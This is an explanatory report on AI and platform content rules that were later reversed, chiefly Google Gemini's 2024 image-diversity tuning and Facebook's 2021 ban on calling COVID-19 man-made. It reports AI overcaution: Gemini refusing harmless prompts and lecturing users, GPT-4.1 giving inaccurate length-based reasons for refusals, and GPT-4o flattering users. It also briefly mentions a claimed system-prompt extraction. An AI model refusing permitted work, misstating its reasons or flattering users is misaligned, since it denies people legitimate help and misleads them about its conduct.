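# AI and platform content rules that built in contested judgments and were later reversed

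## What a content rule is and what counts as reversing one

A content rule is an instruction, written or learned, that determines what an AI system will produce or what an automated moderation system will remove, demote or label. Companies that run chatbots, image generators and social platforms set these rules, and governments sometimes do too. Many content rules cause little argument, such as those that stop a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb. Others reflect one side of an ongoing dispute, and some of those were later reversed, including Facebook's 2021 ban on the claim that COVID-19 was man-made and the tuning behind Google Gemini's images of people in 2024.

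Rules of this sort often rest on an era-bound judgment, one that looked settled to the rule's writers because of when and where they wrote, but that other people disputed then or later. To tell an era-bound judgment from a plain mistake, or from a sound judgment that lost a political fight, readers need to know what the rule contained, where in the system it sat and exactly what its owner changed.

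### Where a rule can sit

If a company decides that its chatbot must not say that people from region R brought disease D into the country, someone has to turn that decision into a form a machine can act on. Where they put the rule affects how fast the company can reverse it, who can tell that it exists, and what remains after someone deletes the text.

Content rules are most visible in published policies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it describes the behaviour OpenAI wants but not how OpenAI produces it. The text usually aims zero to three months ahead of the current models, and training may lag behind it. An editor could therefore delete "do not state X", and readers could spot the change by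 comparing editions, but the chatbot would keep avoiding X until an engineer changed something else. Companies sometimes announce such edits. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update to the Model Spec on 18 August 2026 that, among other things, removed outdated guidance for an older type of model.

Besides the public text, companies write instructions for human raters, who write model answers, score them, or sort posts into allowed and forbidden. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process on platforms: policy staff write guidelines, raters use them to label examples, and engineers train a model on the labels. A guideline on X would have to settle cases that the public policy doesn't address, such as a post that quotes X to rebut it. The company can reissue the guideline quickly, and outsiders rarely see either version. But the paper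 notes that relabelling old data after a revision is often impractical, so each new model can still learn the old rule from two years of posts marked "violating" under the old guideline.

Fine-tuning puts the rule into the model itself through further training on chosen examples or ratings, after the model has learned from a huge body of general text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. Engineers first train the model on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. The model then writes its own answers, and the engineers score them and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. To install the rule on X, they would include examples that decline to assert X and give low scores to answers that assert it. The result is often a refusal, meaning that the system declines to answer a request or carry it out.

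Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, explains that fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the learned numbers that also hold its knowledge and skills, contrary to the common idea that it adds a removable filter to a neutral core. Nobody can open the finished model and find a line stating a rule learned this way, and the rule remains when people download the model. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found refusals on Chinese political topics in both the online chatbot and the downloadable version of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that people can run on their own machines.

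Changing a rule in a model's weights takes a new round of training. Each of the five major updates OpenAI released to its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT over roughly a year involved such a round. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of methods for updating models, describes the standard pipeline as having no way to incorporate a later policy change without running the whole alignment stage again.

Even then, the old rule may still affect the model. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model on answers to opinion surveys. They made eleven versions, ranging from one that always gave the Republican majority's answer to one that almost always gave the Democratic majority's. They then tried to bring each version back to an even balance. A second round of the same supervised training, on a roughly balanced mix of answers, worked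 for all eleven. Preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, was much less effective. A balanced mix left the versions close to where they had started, and the extreme ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become balanced. Under some sequences of training methods, certain versions never became balanced, whatever the mix.

The same team used slanted models to answer ordinary test questions, including school mathematics, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up the slant, although none of the training questions asked for an opinion. These were small models answering multiple-choice surveys, and refusals in commercial chatbots may behave differently. Consistent with this, *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that the supervised stage of training sets a stance that later stages mostly preserve, though strong enough preference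 data can override it.

Retraining can also damage rules that the company wants to keep. *Thomson* (2026) reports a method that shifts a model's stance on contested geopolitical topics but lowers its refusal rate for unsafe requests by 0.8 percentage points. The comparison methods shifted the stance less and also reduced refusals of unsafe requests.

A system prompt is far easier to edit. It is text that the developer places before the user's message to steer the model, and "do not state X" would be one line of it. In late April 2025, by OpenAI's account, the company released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. Staff recognised the problem on a Sunday and edited the system prompt that night. Restoring the previous model took around 24 hours, even though that model already existed. Deleting a line from a system prompt leaves no trace in the model's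 weights, and users do not normally see the prompt, but someone may have saved a copy. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the flawed version into revealing its prompt, which he then compared with the one in use after the rollback.

Prompt rewriting alters the user's request before it reaches the model that answers it. If someone asks for a poster blaming region R for the disease, the model might instead receive a request for a poster about preventing the disease. A programmer can change the rewriting step about as fast as a system prompt, but users are less likely to notice the rewriting because they see only their own words and the finished poster. Once the company removes the step, its effects remain only in saved outputs and in any model later trained on them.

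The last place is a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories such as allowed and forbidden. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the task as estimating the probability that a piece of content violates a given policy. The company picks a threshold, and software blocks whatever scores above it. A chatbot's owner can run a classifier on the user's request, the model's answer, or both; a social platform runs one on posts. The company can move the threshold quickly, but changing what counts as a violation ordinarily requires new labels and new training, unless the classifier reads the written policy at run time, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard does according to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann and Turk, 2026).

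A classifier can also depart from the policy it is meant to enforce. OpenAI's policy on violence permits neutral description, which it distinguishes from extremely graphic material. But Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) found in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* that the company's moderation classifier flagged encyclopedia text about Joe Biden's family because it mentioned the car accident that killed his first wife and daughter.

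Most systems keep rules in several of these places. A company that withdraws a rule from its published policy may still have it in the model's weights, in a filter and in a store of old labels, and the rule will then still affect users.

### Factual, moral and prudential judgments

The ban on X rests on at least three judgments. The factual judgment is that people from region R did not bring the disease, so X is false. The moral judgment is that X degrades a population by treating it as a source of contamination. The prudential judgment is that letting X circulate does more harm than removing it, perhaps because some readers will attack people from R.

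Different evidence bears on each of them. Genetic samples of the disease might settle where it came from, but they wouldn't show whether the sentence insults anyone. Whether a sentence is true doesn't determine whether it degrades or harms people. In its account of the Model Spec, OpenAI concedes that models often work in areas where "there is no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree", and adds that greater intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs a model should make.

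The prudential judgment depends on the factual one. Let *H* be the harm that X does if it circulates, *p* the probability that X is true, and *V* the value that the public loses if a true X is removed. In this deliberately crude model, removal makes sense when *H* is greater than *p* × *V*. Suppose *H* is 10 and *V* is 100, in the same unit. At *p* = 0.05 the expected loss from removal is 5, so the rule is justified. At *p* = 0.2 the expected loss is 20, so it is not. Rule-makers who regard the question as closed set *p* at zero, so they count no expected loss from removal. They can therefore adopt a bad rule because they are overconfident about a fact, even if they estimated the danger of the claim correctly.

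Real refusals show the same mixture. Dai and colleagues asked several models to repeat Wikipedia articles on social issues and collected the reasons the models gave for declining. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, gave a factual reason for declining the article "Tech bro", saying that it contained recent claims about real people that the model could not verify. It gave a moral reason for declining "Ethnic stereotype", citing derogatory content about protected groups, and a prudential one for "Weinstein effect", saying that the allegations might be defamatory. The researchers warn that such explanations may not be reliable. GPT-4.1, an earlier OpenAI model, attributed about 70 per cent of its refusals to the length of the text. It gave this reason for declining an article on the persecution of Uyghurs, though it had repeated more than 380 longer texts.

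### Withdrawal, narrowing and repair

A company can reverse a content rule in three ways. It can withdraw the rule, so that the chatbot may state X. It can narrow the rule by applying it to fewer cases or attaching a milder penalty. For example, the platform might remove posts stating X only if they also call for violence, or it might label posts instead of removing them. Finally, it can repair the rule by keeping the aim and changing only how the rule is carried out. If the filter for X also blocked medical papers on the spread of the disease, the company might replace the filter but still forbid X.

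OpenAI's 2025 rollback of an update that made ChatGPT too flattering was a repair in this sense. The Model Spec discouraged flattery before the update, and OpenAI kept that aim when it restored the old model. ChatGPT's behaviour changed twice within a week, so anyone who looked only at the behaviour could have mistaken the episode for a change of policy.

None of the three kinds of reversal proves that the original judgment was wrong. It may have been reasonable until new evidence arrived that nobody could have had earlier. Circumstances may also have changed. For example, a prudential case for removing X during an outbreak can lapse when the outbreak ends, even though X is still false. The judgment may have been sound but poorly implemented. Or a company may give way to a new government, a new owner, advertisers or a lawsuit while its staff's beliefs stay the same. A rule's survival doesn't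 prove that the judgment was right either, since a poor rule can survive because nobody powerful objects to it. Finding out whether the judgment was wrong requires evidence about the judgment itself, such as later data on the factual claim or measurements of what happened with and without the rule.

### What qualifies as a case

A case qualifies if the rule contained a contested judgment, a machine applied the rule, and someone documented the change. Documentation can be a company announcement, dated versions of a policy, or an official finding.

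Requiring documents excludes many changes in behaviour, because models change without notice. Dai and colleagues reran their test every two weeks in the summer of 2025, using articles on 421 social issues. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for Israel-related articles rose from 20 to 60 per cent. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for articles on abortion rose from zero to 20 per cent, around the time that Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion medication, and GPT-4.1's rate rose soon afterwards. The researchers then ran GPT-4.1 on the article "Abortion" another hundred times and never got the full text back, so chance does not explain that refusal. OpenAI had announced no relevant change of policy, and Dai and colleagues say they cannot tell whether a decision, a technical update or something else caused these shifts. An outside test can show that a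 model's behaviour changed, but it seldom shows whether the change reflects a new judgment or what that judgment is.

The sample includes only documented reversals. It omits rules that lasted and rules that companies dropped silently, so the cases cannot show how often content rules fail.

This report covers automated moderation on social platforms alongside chatbots and image generators because their methods overlap. Platforms turn a written policy into labels and use the labels to build a classifier, and OpenAI designed its own moderation classifier to work as part of ChatGPT. Platforms had also moderated at scale for years before chatbots reached a mass public, and their published policies allow some of the clearest before-and-after comparisons. The stakes differ, however, because a platform enforcing a content rule removes something a person wrote, and that person may be able to appeal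 to a human reviewer. When a chatbot follows the same rule, it withholds text that has not yet been written, and no human moderator reviews the request before it answers.

One case differs from the others because the rule is still in force. In July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the US federal government would contract only for language models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". The resulting federal order qualifies because it reacts to earlier content rules, which the administration regarded as ideological, and builds in a contested judgment of its own.

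## Google Gemini's images of people, 2024

Text-to-image generators draw pictures from written descriptions. If someone asks for "a doctor" without giving a race or gender, the generator still has to draw a particular person, and the result reflects the pictures in its training data. Early generators drew a narrow range of people. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which models drew doctors as men and nurses as women, and drew white people for "attractive" and people of colour for "poor". Google tried to correct this tendency in its chatbot Gemini with a diversity intervention, which is any tuning or prompt rewriting meant to make generated images show people of varied race or gender. OpenAI had been doing something similar for a year and a half by then.

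### OpenAI's earlier intervention

OpenAI's safety work had made the problem worse. The company filtered the training images for DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator, and its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that the filtering created or amplified biases towards certain demographic groups. A generator roughly reproduces the mix of images it was trained on, so removing some of them changes what it produces. For example, OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that filters for sexual imagery had caught a disproportionate number of pictures of women.

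OpenAI announced a correction to DALL·E 2 on 18 July 2022, according to ForkLog's *OpenAI reduces bias and enhances safety in DALL-E 2* (2022). OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* says the new technique was applied at the system level when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". The stated aim was to reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI gave no baseline, so the share of users saying this could have risen from 3 to 36 per cent, or only from 0.5 to 6 per cent. The figure also doesn't show whether the added diversity suited the request.

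OpenAI released DALL·E 3 in October 2023 and this time described how it varied the people in images. In an early trial, the people generated tended to be white, young and female. OpenAI therefore changed ChatGPT's instructions for rewriting users' requests, so that vague requests for people became more specific and varied before reaching the image model. OpenAI warned in the system card that such rewriting may alter a prompt's meaning. Early versions of the rewriting sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human features to things that weren't human. OpenAI also conceded that its default mix might not match the make-up of "every, or even any," specific culture.

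The card includes scores for how well different set-ups produced the behaviour OpenAI wanted, which are meaningful only relative to each other. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the revised ones 64.0. Adding a second model, which rewrote the prompt again, raised the score to 77.1, but OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version because of trade-offs among speed, performance and user experience. Four months before Google released its own feature, a competitor had therefore published the technique, its main hazard and the fact that the better version took more computing to run.

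### Launch, pause and return

Google added image generation to its chatbot Bard, soon renamed Gemini, on 1 February 2024 (*Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features*, 2024). The feature was free, worked in English in most countries and used the Imagen 2 image model. Google's *Bard's latest updates* listed the safeguards: watermarks, limits on violent, offensive and sexually explicit content, and filters against pictures of named people. The announcement did not mention race or gender.

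Within three weeks users were sharing pictures that contradicted well-known history. Quartz reported images of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers, and Mind Matters (2024) mentioned female "founding fathers" of the United States. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) adds Vikings and female popes. Other users got no picture. *Should We Fear the Woke A.I* (2024), a New York Times opinion column, collected reports that Gemini refused requests for groups specified as white but not requests for groups of other races. Gemini also responded with a lecture about "harmful stereotypes" when a user requested an image in the style of Norman Rockwell, the American illustrator.

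Jack Krawczyk, a senior director on the Gemini product, responded on 21 February that generating a wide range of people was generally good because people around the world used Gemini, but that it was "missing the mark here". The next day Google paused all generation of images of people, according to Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* (2024). On 23 February Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, published an explanation. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the responses "completely unacceptable" in a memo to employees, according to Quartz.

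The pause lasted six months. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) reports that Google announced the feature's return on 28 August 2024. Gemini would start generating images of people again over the following days, using a newer model, Imagen 3, first for paying subscribers and in English. Google's *New in Gemini* said that the company had made technical improvements and worked on better evaluation sets, red-teaming exercises (in which testers try to provoke bad output) and "clear product principles". Gemini would still not produce photorealistic images of identifiable individuals, depictions of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes.

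### An overbroad range and an excess of caution

In Raghavan (2024), *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google gave two causes for the failure. The tuning meant to vary the people in the pictures did not account for requests "that should clearly not show a range", and over time the model became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

Raghavan defended the purpose of the tuning. Gemini's users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, may want to see varied people. But a request for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" states the person's race, and a request set in a particular culture or period can imply it.

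A rule that looks only for words about race and gender will misfire on prompts of this last kind. A request for "a pope" contains no racial term or gendered adjective, so a condition like the one OpenAI published in 2022 would treat it as unspecified. The system might then request a pope who is a South Asian woman, and the image model would draw one. To avoid this error, the system would have to take into account, before varying the request, that the Catholic Church has had only male popes. Friedrich and colleagues found the same difference in tests of other generators, which did better with words that state the attribute, such as "firewoman", than with words that only imply it, such as "pope".

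Gemini's excess caution led it to refuse requests, a separate problem from the false pictures. Switching off the tuning for variety would have stopped Gemini from drawing female popes, but it might still have refused to draw the white veterinarian. Raghavan said only that the model had wrongly interpreted some very bland prompts as sensitive. He did not say what had changed since the launch, or whether the fault was in the model's weights, a filter or its instructions.

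His account also does not explain why users reported more refusals for white people than for black people. If Gemini had simply become more likely to refuse any request that mentioned race, it should have refused requests for black teachers about as often as requests for white ones. The reports collected in the New York Times column suggest that the word "white" itself triggered refusals, but they are anecdotes, and users who got an ordinary picture had little reason to post it. Researchers had little chance to count refusals because Google switched the feature off, and Wan and colleagues say they could not include Gemini in their tests for that reason.

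### The probable rewriting step

Google has not explained exactly which part of the system was tuned to vary the people in images. In the most likely arrangement, which Tom's Guide described, Gemini added its own wording to the user's request and sent the result to Imagen 2, which generated the picture. Gemini probably had a standing instruction to vary the people in requests for everyday scenes, and for some reason the system applied it to every picture of people. Text said to be Gemini's instructions circulated online, but Google has not confirmed that it is authentic.

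The best public evidence for this arrangement is a small experiment described in the article. When asked for people from medieval England, ImageFX, a separate Google tool that also used Imagen 2, produced pictures that matched the historical population. If the tuning had been in Imagen 2's weights, it should have affected ImageFX as well. However, the experiment covered only some prompts, and Google may have configured the two products differently in other ways.

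Raghavan's statement that Google "tuned" the feature doesn't show whether Google fine-tuned the model's weights or edited a system prompt. OpenAI's system card for DALL·E 3 uses "tuning" for editing a system prompt.

### What diversity wording does to historical accuracy

Wan and colleagues built a benchmark called DoFaiR to measure the problem on models that researchers could still use. It has 756 entries, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each entry names a historical event, a class of people who took part, the groups present and the group that predominated. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o generated the events and then labelled the participants using retrieved Wikipedia passages. Two people checked 130 entries and judged about 93 per cent of the labels correct.

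The researchers asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0, an openly available generator, to draw the faces of representative participants. They made each request with and without wording that encouraged diversity. One version of this wording was "from diverse gender / racial groups". The other added the condition "if all individuals can be" participants, irrespective of gender, skin colour or race. A classifier then sorted the faces into seven racial groups and two genders.

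Two of the four measures matter most here. Accuracy on the groups involved is the share of all possible groups that the picture correctly includes or correctly leaves out. Excess diversity is the number of groups drawn minus the number truly present, divided by the number of possible groups.

Suppose only one of the seven racial groups took part in an event, and a picture of it shows three, including the right one. The picture correctly includes one group and omits four, so accuracy is 5/7, or about 71 per cent. It shows two groups too many, so excess diversity is 2/7, or about 29 per cent. Now suppose the picture shows only one group, the wrong one. It correctly omits five groups, so accuracy is still 5/7, but excess diversity is zero. The excess measure depends only on how many groups appear, so it can be zero even when a picture replaces everyone. And because accuracy includes groups correctly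 left out, a picture that most viewers would call plainly false can score 71 per cent.

The results for DALL·E 3 on race were as follows.

| Wording of the request | Accuracy on groups involved | Excess diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.90% | 18.98% |
| "From diverse … groups" | 56.63% | 28.44% |
| The same, with retrieved facts | 68.55% | 14.95% |
| "If all individuals can be …" | 56.39% | 31.01% |
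| The same, with retrieved facts | 69.46% | 14.40% |

Both kinds of diversity wording lowered DALL·E 3's accuracy by more than eight percentage points. The version beginning with "if" lowered it as much as the other, even though it reads like a condition that many of these events would not meet. Even without a request for diversity, DALL·E 3 drew more racial groups than had been present, so the wording made an existing error worse. On Stable Diffusion, the two versions reduced racial accuracy less, from 63.70 per cent to 60.79 and 58.56 per cent.

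The researchers then tried two fixes. Asking a language model to reason step by step before writing the image prompt brought racial accuracy back to 64.81 per cent with one wording and 62.92 per cent with the other. In some cases the model correctly wrote that only men had taken part in an event but still changed the picture. Giving the model Wikipedia passages about the participants raised accuracy above that of the plain request. However, the test favours this second fix, because the researchers retrieved the passages with the same kind of query they had used to label the correct answers. A commercial system facing unfamiliar requests would probably gain less.

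The paper's main figure, a 181.66 per cent increase in divergence from real diversity, calls for caution. It averages four increases for DALL·E 3: about 50 and 63 per cent on race, and about 309 and 305 per cent on gender. The gender increases are so large partly because the plain requests produced an excess of only 5.22 per cent. One of the two DALL·E 3 gender results also matches the corresponding Stable Diffusion result to two decimal places on all four measures, which looks like a copying error. The two race increases alone average about 57 per cent.

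DoFaiR shows what happens when a system applies diversity wording to requests with a historical answer, which is the fault Raghavan described in Gemini's tuning. It doesn't test the same wording on requests that have no historical answer, such as "a person walking a dog".

*FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically why the kind of request matters. Suppose that every query has *k* possible answers, here demographic groups, and that a model answers a share *a* of the queries correctly. The paper uses entropy to measure how evenly the model's answers are spread across the groups, from 0 for a single group to 1 for a perfectly even spread. It proves that each level of accuracy has an upper limit on evenness. The limit is 1 when *a* equals 1/*k*, the accuracy of guessing, and falls to 0 when *a* is 1. With two groups and 90 per cent accuracy, the limit is about 0.47.

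The limit applies only if someone demands both qualities of the same queries, so Huang and colleagues divide their test. Some prompts ask for a portrait of a person who represents the highest or lowest value of a US statistic, and for these they want the factual answer. Others ask for someone likely to shoplift in a supermarket, and for these they want variety, since a statistic about a group doesn't identify an individual. A designer who sorts requests this way can avoid much of the conflict, but the sorting involves judgment, because "a chief executive" could be a request for a typical holder of the job or for anyone who might hold it.

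### Explanations of the failure

Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, blamed the episode mainly on insufficient testing. The promises of extensive testing and better evaluation sets, which Raghavan made in February and Google repeated in August, fit that explanation. So does the opinion of Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit quoted in Tom's Guide, who thought the diversity instruction reasonable for a global audience and supposed that Google had not anticipated its effect on historical figures. But the error was easy to find, since users came across it within weeks through ordinary requests, and OpenAI had already warned that rewriting a prompt could change its meaning. Poor testing explains how the fault reached the public, but not why nobody at Google requested an image of a pope or, if someone did, why nobody acted on the result.

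Critics blamed the company's beliefs. An unnamed former researcher at Google Brain, one of the company's AI laboratories, called the model "just a reflection of the people who trained it", according to an article in The Free Press, an American news site, cited by Mind Matters. The statistician Nate Silver argued that Google's explanation didn't make sense, and warned that another company's product might be biased in a different direction. The strongest evidence for the critics' view is Gemini's written answers, which image tuning can't explain. The New York Times column cites a journalist who found that Gemini would argue for having no children but not for having a large family.

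This explanation has weaknesses too. The examples came from people looking for bias, and the former employee is anonymous. Shared beliefs at Google might explain why the company worried about showing too few black people but not too few white people. They don't explain the images of black soldiers in Nazi-era uniform, which served nobody's political aims and were withdrawn by the company within days. The underlying aim also wasn't unique to Google. OpenAI had adopted and published it in 2022 without any comparable scandal.

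Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, offered another explanation in TIME. She argued that Google had treated all uses of the product as one use. She said developers should list a system's foreseeable uses, including malicious ones, and work out a good result for each. Someone might want historical images or diverse ones, and the request might be ambiguous. She thought Google's developers had largely got another part of the work right by foreseeing that the generator would overrepresent white people in neutral or positive scenes. She guessed that Google took this risk seriously because a bias towards white people was an obvious public relations danger, and that staff skilled in anticipating different uses lacked influence.

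Mitchell was defending her own field against the charge that it had caused the failure, and she was inferring Gemini's design from outside. Still, her account fits the details best. It predicts good results for generic requests and bad ones for historical requests, which is the division Raghavan described, and the DoFaiR results show a similar failure in another company's model. Her account is also compatible with the other explanations. A team that shared one worry could have written tests for that worry alone, and a system that drew female popes would have passed them. Outsiders can't determine how much each factor contributed without knowing which prompts Google tried before the launch, and Google's public explanation doesn't include that information.

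### Whether Google gave up the judgment

Google's statements describe fixing the tuning for variety rather than dropping it. Krawczyk defended the wide range of people while the images were still circulating. Two days later Raghavan repeated that users "may want to receive a range of people" for generic requests, and he treated the historical images as a failure to recognise exceptions. The six-month pause also suggests a fix, because if the tuning was only a line or two of instructions to the chatbot, Google could have deleted it in an afternoon and gone back to using Imagen 2 without it. However, Google may also have been waiting for Imagen 3. The August announcement did not say whether the tuning for variety had survived, and its only statement to users about design principles was that they would "remain in control of the creative process".

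Later measurements suggest that the old problem has returned or was never fixed in the image models themselves. In 2025, Friedrich and colleagues tested Imagen 3 and eight other generators on DivBench, their set of 60 prompts. Twenty of the prompts, such as "farmer" and "professor", leave race and gender open. The other forty, such as "pope", "samurai" and "medieval European peasant", fix one of the two. The researchers generated a hundred images for each prompt and scored them for precision and recall. Precision is the share of depicted groups that fit the prompt, and recall is the share of fitting groups that the generator depicted. For gender, a generator that draws popes of both sexes has a precision of one half and full recall. If it draws only male professors, it has full precision and a recall of one half.

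Imagen 3 and DALL·E 3 scored high on precision and low on recall. They seldom put the wrong people into historical roles, but showed too narrow a range of people when the prompt did not specify whom to show. Adobe's Firefly showed the opposite pattern. It inserted inappropriate variety more often than the others, but had the best combined score because that score penalises a female pope and an all-male set of professors equally. The public in 2024, by contrast, had reacted far more harshly to false historical images than to stereotyped ordinary ones.

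DivBench also indicates that the exception Google needed is technically feasible. Friedrich and colleagues had a language model decide which genders and racial groups suited each prompt, took a majority vote over several attempts, and added the result to the prompt. This step improved Stable Diffusion 3.5's precision and recall, and both were higher than Firefly's. The benchmark is small, and the researchers acknowledge that other ways of assigning groups would be equally valid. One entry treats "Olympic medal winner" as a prompt with a fixed race, which is hard to defend.

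For much of history, nobody has a reliable answer to check generated images against. *Beyond Overcorrection* relies on Wikipedia and its companion database Wikidata, which record the sex of every king of France. *Synthetic History* (2025), a benchmark of generated scenes from the past, covers general activities in broad periods and concludes that a factual baseline could not be established for all of them. It uses a language model's estimates of plausible demographics instead, and calls these a coarse approximation. Raghavan's phrase about cases that should "clearly" not show a range applies to popes and Nazi-era soldiers but gives less guidance for a crowd in a medieval port.

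Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a newer Google model, produces mostly white people when the prompt doesn't specify race. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) asked it for photorealistic pictures of "a person", "someone", "an individual" and "a human being", 400 times each. Classification software labelled 95.9 per cent of the 1,600 people as white, none as black or Asian, and 93.7 per cent as women. On the same prompts, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced 96.9 per cent white people, but 70.6 per cent of its people were men. The racial labels are somewhat uncertain because Gemini's people had a fairly wide range of measured skin tones, though Balestrio suggests that make-up and warm lighting account for part of that range.

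In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) used more specific requests. They asked three generators for people with particular occupations, surnames and home towns, using 150 prompts with a hundred images each, and compared the results with US census data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the people pictured by race. It agreed substantially with two human raters overall but was unreliable on Hispanic people. One of the generators, Google's Imagen 4 Fast, overrepresented white people by 20 per cent on the occupation prompts. It underrepresented black people on every prompt where their census share exceeded 5 per cent, and drew only 172 people classified as black in the whole test. Its pictures of people from Baltimore showed far too many white people.

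These audits do not show that Google abandoned its aim. Balestrio used Google's programming interface, not the Gemini app, and Mucher and colleagues also prompted the models directly. If Google still varies requests in the chatbot, as it probably did in 2024, neither study would have detected it. The audits do show that the underlying models need some correction to produce the range of people that Raghavan described. Google might also have applied the correction more cautiously after the scandal without announcing the change. The US federal order of July 2025 on "ideologically neutral" models, which cites images of this kind, gives Google another reason for caution.

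Some critics had wanted Google to drop the aim. Ryan Carrier, who runs an organisation that certifies AI systems, told Tom's Guide that the diversity filter resembled affirmative action for images and could be illegal, given recent court rulings. The legal argument looks weak for a private company's pictures. Mucher and colleagues explain that the constitutional rule concerns classifying people by race to distribute benefits or burdens, and a fictional firefighter in an image receives neither. But they think a public body would take a legal risk by requiring AI companies to meet demographic targets.

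Apart from its legal claim, Carrier's objection raises the question of which population a generic picture should resemble. OpenAI chose the world's population in 2022. Mucher and colleagues used the US census as a reference point but did not call it the right answer. They note that 5 per cent of American lawyers are black, and ask whether a generator should reproduce that share or present a more equal future. The choice of population can reverse a ranking of generators. In their test, Stable Diffusion 3.5 was furthest from the census, partly because it drew so many Asian people, but many of those pictures would count in its favour under a global standard.

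## Facebook's ban on the claim that COVID-19 was man-made, 2021

Facebook publicly announced its ban on the claim that COVID-19 was man-made, whereas Google never published the instruction that varied the people in Gemini's pictures. *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*, a web page by Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice president for integrity, contains both the announcement of the ban and the later announcement of its end. The page grew as Facebook's pandemic rules changed.

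On 8 February 2021 Facebook expanded the list of false claims it would remove from Facebook and Instagram, and began enforcing the change immediately. The additions included the claims that "COVID-19 is man-made or manufactured", that vaccines do not prevent the diseases they target, that catching a disease is safer than being vaccinated against it, and that vaccines are toxic, dangerous or a cause of autism. The company called these claims "debunked" and said it had consulted leading health organisations, including the World Health Organization (WHO).

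On 26 May, 107 days later, Facebook announced that it would "no longer remove the claim that COVID-19 is man-made or manufactured". It cited "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19" and consultation with public health experts. The announcement did not mention the three vaccine claims.

The change narrowed Facebook's restrictions on the claim and left a milder penalty in place, although news reports described it as the lifting of a ban. Under the February policy, fact-checkers could review any COVID-19 claim that was not on the removal list, and Facebook would label and demote any they rated false. Fact-checkers were still examining the man-made claim a week after the change. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, disputed a Facebook post of 2 June which claimed that a scientist's email showed the virus "looked manufactured".

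### "Man-made" and "leaked from a laboratory"

The words "man-made or manufactured" describe how the virus came to exist, while a laboratory leak is a claim about how it reached people. If researchers collected a natural virus from a bat and one of them caught it at work, the virus would have leaked from a laboratory without being man-made. Read literally, Facebook's rule allowed people to say this had happened. An engineered virus that escaped would fit both descriptions. The virus's genome may show signs of engineering, but it can't show whether a technician was infected with a natural sample. Investigators would need laboratory records and blood tests for that.

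Few people distinguished the claim that the virus was man-made from the claim that it leaked from a laboratory. AFP's *Facebook reverses ban on content suggesting Covid-19 is man-made* (2021) opened by describing the banned posts as suggesting that the virus "emerged from a laboratory". In a June 2021 letter to Facebook, Jordan and Comer (2021), two Republican members of Congress, cited some news stories about a ban on "lab leak" or "Wuhan lab" stories and others about a ban on "man-made" claims. Soave's *Biden White House Pressured Facebook To Censor Lab Leak Posts* (2023) used "lab leak" in its headline and quoted an email that used "man-made". The House Judiciary Committee's *The Censorship-Industrial Complex* (2024), a staff report produced under the committee's Republican majority, switches between the two terms within a page.

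Facebook's own staff also conflated the claim that the virus was man-made with the claim that it leaked from a lab. According to the committee's report, an internal email to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, in early June 2021 referred to what the company had been removing as the "Wuhan lab leak theory". If senior staff used that shorthand, some of the people and software enforcing the rule may also have applied it to posts about a leak of a natural virus. Rosen's page gives no count or examples of posts removed under this claim, so outsiders can't tell how often that happened. Some users may also have avoided discussing a leak because they had seen news reports that Facebook had banned the subject.

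### How Facebook enforced its COVID-19 rules

Facebook's ordinary process for handling false posts started with human fact-checkers. By April 2020 it was working with more than 60 organisations that rated posts in over 50 languages. When one of them rated a post false, Facebook showed the post to fewer users and added a warning. Software then searched for duplicates of the same story. About 4,000 fact-checking articles led to warnings on about 40 million posts in March 2020, or roughly 10,000 posts per article, and about 7,500 articles led to warnings on some 50 million posts in April, or nearly 6,700 per article. A single mistaken rating could therefore affect thousands of posts that no fact-checker had read.

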